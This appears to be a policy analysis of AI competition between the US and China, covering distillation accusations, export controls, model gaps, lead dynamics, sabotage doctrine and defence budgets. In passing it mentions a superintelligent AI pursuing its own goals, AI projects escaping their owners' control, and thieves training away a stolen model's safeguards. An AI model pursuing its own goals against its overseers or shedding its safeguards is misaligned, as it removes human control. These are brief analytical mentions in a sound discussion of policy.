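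OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation as early as January 2025, according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026). In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company saw 16,000 suspicious requests over two days in July and linked similar activity to more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether one actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. Google also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property, according to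 Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

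Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows almost any use.

The advisory also says Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 later that month. Data from Fable 5 could therefore have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training. This timing is more consistent with a company that uses distillation to refine its model than with one that depends on distillation for the whole model.

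### What the accused companies and other critics say

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters, whose report Internazionale published as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek had addressed the older accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

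The Chinese embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as a new form of technology control, prompted by American unease about China's open models. China's commerce ministry has said that American companies distil Chinese models too. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post claim cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

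That article also raises the charge of hypocrisy, since American developers trained their models on pirated books and text taken from the web. This is a fair objection to their moral complaint, but it does not affect whether distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. The developers' commercial motive matters more when judging the evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell expensive closed models that compete with cheap open ones, and they gain if governments treat the open ones as stolen. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions, but says the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer.

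Better evidence came in November. Z.ai missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month, partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

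If these accounts are right, the two companies relied on distillation enough that losing it disrupted their schedules. But the sources are anonymous, and Z.ai also faced new limits on renting chips. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month. So distillation probably saves these companies months of work on some models, but it doesn't explain most of what they can do.

### How the United States has responded

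On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Asia Times reports that he also acknowledged that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. They can still match its scores on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*.

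In NSTM-4 the administration committed itself to:

- share information about the campaigns with American AI companies;
- help those companies coordinate their defences;
- work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation;
- explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

None of this penalized anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also shared little information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because they weren't sure what antitrust rules allowed.

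The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum. The bill would require the government to identify the companies responsible within 180 days, publish a list of them and consider restricting exports to them. It would allow, but not require, the president to impose sanctions. The bill was not among the three that congressional leaders agreed in December to add to the annual defence act.

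In June, President Trump also ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). An interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. But *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

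Penalties would also hurt American companies, many of which build products on Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions could make their licences and payments illegal. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* instead called for measures that address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The November rule on rented computing power does part of this, although it applies whether or not a company distils. In guidance published on 1 December, the Commerce Department gave some data-centre operators that already serve customers covered by the rule until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

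### Open weights and published methods

If a developer releases a model's weights, rivals don't have to distil it secretly. Anyone can train the model further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, or use its outputs to train another model. The developer can't take the weights back, even if it regrets the release or its government objects.

Running a large open model still requires hardware. V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so holding them takes at least nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model of 3 trillion weights, the reported size of GLM-5.5, would need 38. Developers also rarely release their training data or all of their code with the weights, so a company can adapt an open model to its own needs without learning everything it would need to make the next one.

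Open weights can spread distilled abilities further. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, a few Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models, and others then adopt them through open weights and published methods. The same could happen in the United States. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's account suggests, some of Claude's ability may have reached Thinking Machines that way.

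Published research gives rivals methods rather than finished models. Google's paper on the Transformer gave later developers the basic design, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 described how the company trained a reasoning model. Within days, the TinyZero project at Berkeley reproduced some of the effect by training a small model to solve a number game, using about $30 of compute. The project confirmed that the method worked outside DeepSeek, though it did not produce a useful general model.

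### Hiring and stolen weights

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed, and this can save the new employer much of the compute it would have used on experiments. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, and Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was still trying to catch up in May 2026, despite having nearly as much compute as Anthropic. Perhaps the new staff needed more time, or much of a laboratory's success depends on teams and tools that individual researchers can't take with them.

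Stolen weights would be more valuable than distilled answers, because the thief would have the entire model, including its broad knowledge, and could train away its safeguards. Even a trillion-weight model fits on a portable drive. In February 2023, Meta gave a large group of outside researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked from that group onto the internet within about a week. Google's threat analysts warned in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI assets, including proprietary models and source code. But the public accusations against Chinese developers that year were about distillation, not stolen weights.

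A stolen model also falls behind quickly. If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every four months, a top model stolen six months ago can handle tasks only about a third as long as today's best models can. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or learn to make its own improvements.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

A rival can also benefit just from knowing that something is possible. When OpenAI presented o1 on 12 September 2024, it revealed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, and that results improved both with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. It kept the algorithm, the training data and the model's full reasoning secret.

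DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1 and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. OpenAI had disclosed its general approach but not how to carry it out. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, two methods that many researchers suspected were behind o1. Neither worked well, but DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler reward for correct final answers.

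The 130 days are an imprecise measure of how long copying takes. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it was already working on the problem. OpenAI had also been developing o1 for some time before showing it, so its real lead was longer than four months. And if the American agencies are right, DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples of reasoning, which is evidence against a large role for distillation. But R1-Zero started from V3, which had learned from web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models.

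The DeepSeek case shows that hiding a model's reasoning isn't enough to keep a method from a competent rival for long, at least while the method needs little compute. We can't tell from this case how much of DeepSeek's speed came from o1.

### What a follower still lacks

A company that copies answers still needs a good base model to train on them. It also needs compute for reinforcement learning, even if another company's model writes every task. Suppose it has 50,000 tasks, its model attempts each one 64 times, and an attempt takes 20,000 tokens. One pass through the tasks then requires generating 64 billion tokens, about twice the estimated size of the three campaigns Anthropic described in February. Better models need harder tasks and longer attempts, which take more compute.

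A rival that wants to copy a model has to wait until the developer gives outsiders access to it. The rival can avoid this delay by discovering better methods itself, but it needs compute for the experiments.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training and smaller releases, while limits on rented chips threaten the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Moonshot, which depends heavily on computing power abroad, has put out major releases about six months apart. A person familiar with its operations said the company expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The person also said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on training systems that use Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge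 Group expects it to become clear in 2027 whether such systems can run long and reliably enough to train models close to the best Western ones.

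## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink?

Better AI helps a leader extend its lead, while distillation, hiring and published methods help its rivals catch up. A small mathematical model shows how these two effects balance, though its numbers are only illustrative.

### A model of the lead

Let G be the gap between the leader and a follower, in doublings of capability. One doubling here means that the follower would need twice its effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) to match the leader. The gap changes at the rate

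dG/dt = u − δG

Here u is the extra progress the leader makes each year because its AI is better, and δ is the rate at which its capability diffuses to the follower. Diffusion is proportional to G because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

Suppose u is 0.6 doublings a year and half of any gap disappears each year, so δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The gap stops changing when u = δG, at 0.6/0.69 ≈ 0.87 doublings. A leader that starts level with its rival is 0.43 doublings ahead after one year and 0.76 after three. A leader that starts two doublings ahead falls to 1.43 after one year and about 1.0 after three. Both gaps approach 0.87, so in this version an early head start has no lasting effect on the gap.

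But u may not be constant. If the feedback claim is right, a leader that is further ahead has a bigger advantage in research agents too. With u = cG, the formula becomes

dG/dt = (c − δ)G

If feedback adds to the lead faster than the lead erodes (c > δ), the lead grows without limit. With c = 1, it doubles about every 2.3 years. If c is smaller than δ, the lead shrinks towards zero unless the leader has some other advantage, such as more chips. If other advantages add a constant 0.6 doublings a year and c is 0.5, the lead settles at about 3.1 doublings, compared with 0.87 without feedback. Feedback can therefore make a lead much larger even when it is too weak to make the lead grow without limit.

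Kwa's estimate implies that AI R&D gets a little over 3% faster for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which allows a rough guess at c. A lead of one doubling, or about 4.5 points, would speed up R&D by about 16%. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 3.1 doublings. Sixteen per cent of that is 0.5 doublings a year, which is the guess at c. The true value is probably lower, because some of the progress comes from buying more chips.

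So c would be below the 0.69 in the example, but nobody has measured δ. If a leader could cut leakage to a quarter of the gap each year, δ would fall to 0.29, and a c of 0.3 would be enough for a runaway lead. Protecting secrets may therefore matter as much as having better research agents.

### How long a model stays on top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since then. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

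These changes are evidence against a runaway lead among the American companies, but counting them overstates how often one company overtakes another. Some of the new leading models came from the same company as the model they replaced, as when o1 replaced o1-mini and o3-pro replaced o3. The margins are also tiny. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score between 156.1 and 156.7, each with an uncertainty range of about ten points.

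Most of the record of companies gaining and losing the lead in AI dates from before AI could do much to widen a lead by speeding up research. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026, so the turnover among leading companies in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of what happens when AI leads a quarter of the work or more.

### Measured gaps between models

Most careful estimates of the larger gaps come from Epoch AI and two government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of models' hacking ability. CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises another of its tests.

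| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | April 2026 | about 8 months |
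| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | July 2026 | about 6 months |

The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI measured the time since the world's best model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which takes nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

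Epoch earlier estimated the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly, if it has changed at all.

AISI found the opposite trend in hacking. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in its tests. GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

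That narrowing may already be over. GLM-5.2 matched models that came before the large jumps in hacking ability of April 2026, and AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat them. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Those models also achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.3 in October.

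### Has China caught up?

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind, according to Epoch AI. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely".

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On an advanced high-school mathematics test, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. No model can get far ahead on a test that easy. CAISI also has a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

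An estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence has the same problem. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese model 3% behind its American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is based on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A gap in scores on one benchmark can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leaders gain points on it.

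Public benchmarks also favour developers that train for them. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could lower the models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

Release dates can also mislead about the size of a lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5, but argues that K3 had not really caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute took the opposite view in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

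But Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a model in Fable 5's class, by March. Even if K3 had equalled Fable 5, Moonshot would have reached that level at least three and a half months after Anthropic, rather than five weeks. Public comparisons miss the delay between a company first using a model and releasing it, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Chinese companies may also delay releases, so the hidden part of the gap is the difference between the two countries' delays. Unreleased models matter most for the feedback claim because they are the models companies use for research.

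By late 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It suggests that tighter rules on rented chips and stronger safeguards against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The evidence for nine months is weak, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, and the article treats Epoch's hacking result as a measure of general ability.

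Chinese developers trail the leader by less time than the gap in compute would suggest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 15 months to reach the leader's present level. Chinese developers have usually needed about half that. Either catching up is easier than the sixfold figure implies, as MIRI's estimates suggest, or distillation and other kinds of diffusion save followers many months.

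AI advances seem to spread less through the movement of researchers. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay researchers roughly an eighth as much as American ones do and offer them less compute for experiments.

The size of the gap has also become a policy question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. They also disagree about how large the lead is now, with estimates ranging from a few weeks to nine months.

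### Why the same lead in months can mean more

A seven-month lead is a bigger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by about 90% after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. That raised the value of a seven-month lead from 4.6 points to 8.8.

If progress kept accelerating, the effect would be much larger. The table shows the leader's advantage, in doublings of software quality, over a follower on the same path but always six months behind. It uses the earlier model of automated research, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case.

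| Pace of progress | When the follower starts | After the leader's 10th doubling | After the leader's 15th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 87% as long as the last | 1.4 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the accelerating case, the leader finishes its 15th doubling after about 30 months. Its software is then more than 70 times as good as the follower's, compared with 2.6 times at the start, although it is still six months ahead. In the slowing case, the same six-month lead eventually gives almost no advantage. Whether a small lead could decide the contest therefore depends heavily on whether the feedback compounds.

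### Could a small lead become decisive?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that it could. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to dominate the world completely. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Competing projects are likely to be months or a few years apart.
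2. Once AI can improve itself, going from roughly human ability to far beyond it may take less time than that.
3. The leader would then have superintelligent AI before any rival had started the same climb.
4. It could use that AI to invent weapons, break into computer systems and outplan its opponents, and so stop them from catching up.

Whether the leading project stays ahead depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if this takes hours or days, two projects are very unlikely to be going through it at the same time. If it takes decades, rivals have plenty of time to copy the leader. If it takes several months, it could go either way, and the measured gaps between projects today are also several months.

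In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought describes how a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. If AI makes economic growth accelerate for years, a country that is slightly ahead on the same path keeps pulling away from the others. If output followed the accelerating row of the table and two equally large countries were six months apart, the leader would end up with about 99% of their combined output. Britain industrialised first but never came close to that position, because its growth did not keep accelerating and other countries copied its machines.

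Diffusion could prevent the same thing from happening with AI, but it takes time. If it closes half the gap each year, it closes only 29% in six months. Diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt a decisive lead if acceleration lasts for years, but not if the leader goes through most of it in a few months. Stolen weights are an exception, since a thief could close nearly the whole gap in a day.

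Physical bottlenecks are a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, who complain that predictions of nanotechnology and vast space projects often rest only on AI becoming more capable, with little analysis of how hard these would be to build. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon that takes three years to produce. If a rival reaches the same design six months later and builds at the same speed, the leader has the weapon alone for six months, after three years in which the rival could anticipate it.

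Hacking doesn't require factories, so a lead in software could turn into power much sooner. But the leader's own computers can still be vulnerable, because a follower can do serious damage with a model half a year behind. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Nuclear weapons raise the standard further, because a leader that wants to dominate a nuclear power by force has to destroy or intercept almost every warhead. Suppose 100 warheads could be used in retaliation and the leader's AI-assisted forces stop each one with 99% probability. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%. At 99.9%, it is still about 10%. The leader would also have to trust these estimates without having tested them in a real war.

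Bostrom discusses the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs but did not use them to take over the world. He suggests that a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might be less cautious than a human government. His point doesn't apply to a government that wants the advantage for itself and remains as cautious as governments usually are.

Nuclear deterrence is much less effective against Davidson's scenario, because a country can't credibly threaten nuclear war over how fast its rival's economy is growing. But it might try to slow that growth in other ways.

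### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would try to stop any one state from pulling far ahead in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They expect a state to sabotage a foreign AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. The state could spy on the project and quietly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or even bomb the data centres.

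Because every great power could sabotage the others' AI projects, none could expect a sprint for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and want to make it more stable, for example by clarifying which actions would provoke which response and by building large data centres away from cities.

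Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states could tell when to act. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training method. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only give a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and a mistake could mean attacking a project that posed no threat or missing one that did. Supporters of MAIM reply that AI companies are poorly protected against spies, so a rival may know a good deal about them.

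It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and the staff still know their methods. A cyberattack might delay the leader by only a few weeks, and the rival would then have to attack again. There is also no single American project to stop. If the best model changes every seven weeks or so, disabling one company leaves several others close behind, and disabling all of them at once would look like the start of a war.

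Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak at this point. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state must strike first, in peacetime, because of something a rival might be about to build, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could cause the disaster that the attacker hoped to avoid, so a leader might reasonably conclude that the threat is a bluff.

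Covert sabotage is more plausible, because the attacker can deny it and stop at any time. It could reduce a lead without helping the follower's own research. But secret attacks with uncertain effects are a poor deterrent, because attacks deter a rival only if it knows about them and expects them to work.

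## Does the competition behave like an arms race?

States that might sabotage one another's data centres clearly see AI as a security matter. But hostility alone doesn't make an arms race, because hostile states often coexist for decades without building up their forces unusually fast.

Michael Wallace set a strict standard in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). In his definition, two or more states are in an arms race if:

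- their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time;
- the growth comes from the rivalry itself and not from domestic causes;
- their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other;
- their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20% to 25%. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5% annual growth and in less than four years at 20%.

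Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on interdependence and comparable strength, but found that spending on military AI was far too low to qualify as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling it would have raised the total by less than 1%.

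### The same test with newer budgets

American plans have since changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A Pentagon official quoted by Janes put the increase at 42%, far above Wallace's threshold.

But $350 billion of the request is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to approve separately from the annual defence budget. Without it, the request is $1.15 trillion, up 9% from about $1.06 trillion the year before, or about 6% after inflation if inflation is 3%. Whether the United States passes Wallace's threshold therefore depends on the mandatory money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses doubt that one-time sums can meet the need, and puts the committee's recommended defence budget at 3.22% of national output,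 well below the Cold War average. The committee did move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the annual budget, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

Requests for AI have grown much faster than the total. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, its first dedicated budget line for them, and most of that was for drones (CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025)). For fiscal 2027 it sought $102.5 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, divides the sum as follows:

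| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones, including $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for logistics | $53.6 billion |
| Government-controlled computing infrastructure for AI | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", mostly classified | $2.4 billion |
| Projects to speed up the military's use of AI | $0.5 billion |

If these categories matched those of 2026, AI and autonomy alone would add about 8 percentage points to the growth of the whole defence budget, but they don't quite match. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* describes an even steeper rise, but the $55B figure covers purchases, research, training and maintenance across several services. Much of the drone spending is also a response to Ukraine and to Iranian attacks in the Middle East, where cheap drones have worn down expensive defences.

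Without the drones, the total is $48.9 billion, nearly ten times the 2020 estimate, which implies growth of 39% a year over seven years. But MeriTalk says the $46 billion is for a multi-year effort. If the Pentagon spent it evenly over five years, the annual total would be about $12 billion and the growth rate about 13%. Both rates are high, but they are based on comparing a plan with an outside estimate. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the Pentagon had no budget line for this infrastructure before 2027.

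China publishes no budget for military AI. In 2021, researchers at CSET used purchase contracts to estimate that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Outside experts think China's real spending is higher than the official figure, though an undercount of the same proportion each year wouldn't change the growth rate.

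There is still no AI arms race by Wallace's criteria, which require abnormal growth on both sides. But Scharre's argument that military AI is too small to matter no longer holds for the United States, at least if Congress grants most of the request.

### Should private spending count?

The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025 and nearly 16 times the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure. Including this corporate spending would put the growth rate far above any threshold for an arms race in the literature.

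Scharre argued that private money weakens the case for calling the competition an arms race, since little of it pays for weapons. Wallace's definition of an arms race also excludes spending growth with domestic causes. It therefore excludes most of Microsoft's and Amazon's spending, because the two companies would still compete for cloud customers if every Chinese AI company closed.

Private data centres still matter to military strength. The Pentagon plans to spend some of its $46 billion on computing that contractors own and operate, and the government showed in June that it can control who uses a company's models. Private AI capacity is therefore like shipyards or steelworks, which a country can use in a war even if they weren't built for one.

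In his CEPA essay, James Lewis adds that it is hard to measure who is ahead in AI. Observers of earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles, but AI has no comparable measure. Lewis would use companies' revenue and market share. Those are sensible measures of commercial success, but they are a poor guide to military advantage because a small team with a good hacking model could matter more in a crisis than a popular chatbot.

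### Why governments and companies call it a race

The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Its main argument is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that a country behind in AI will "fall behind everywhere". Vice President JD Vance fears that an American pause would leave everyone dependent on AI that Beijing controls.

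Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than using systems whose goals don't fully match those of their users. This makes sense if a slower army would lose a war before its better-tested systems could help, but much less sense if an unreliable system is likely to start the war.

Companies have made similar arguments to the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies were asking for favourable rules, but that doesn't make them wrong about China. The State Council's 2017 plan did aim to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

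Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This defensive argument is more convincing than the talk of dominance, because even a short lead gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

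Chinese officials speak more about cooperation. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called on both countries to promote AI's development and governance together, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But China was also competing. It had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says its army wants AI that lets commanders decide faster than their opponents. China also has an interest in calling for cooperation while it catches up.

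### A race without a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the comparison with a race. The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but AI development has no such endpoint, so a country that gets ahead this year has to stay ahead next year. To win permanently, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. They think politicians who want such a victory should say so openly.

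This objection is a good one to the word "race" but a weaker one to "arms race". The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 had no finish line either, and each side kept building because the other did. A contest with no end can also reward speed throughout, as the competition for AI customers does.

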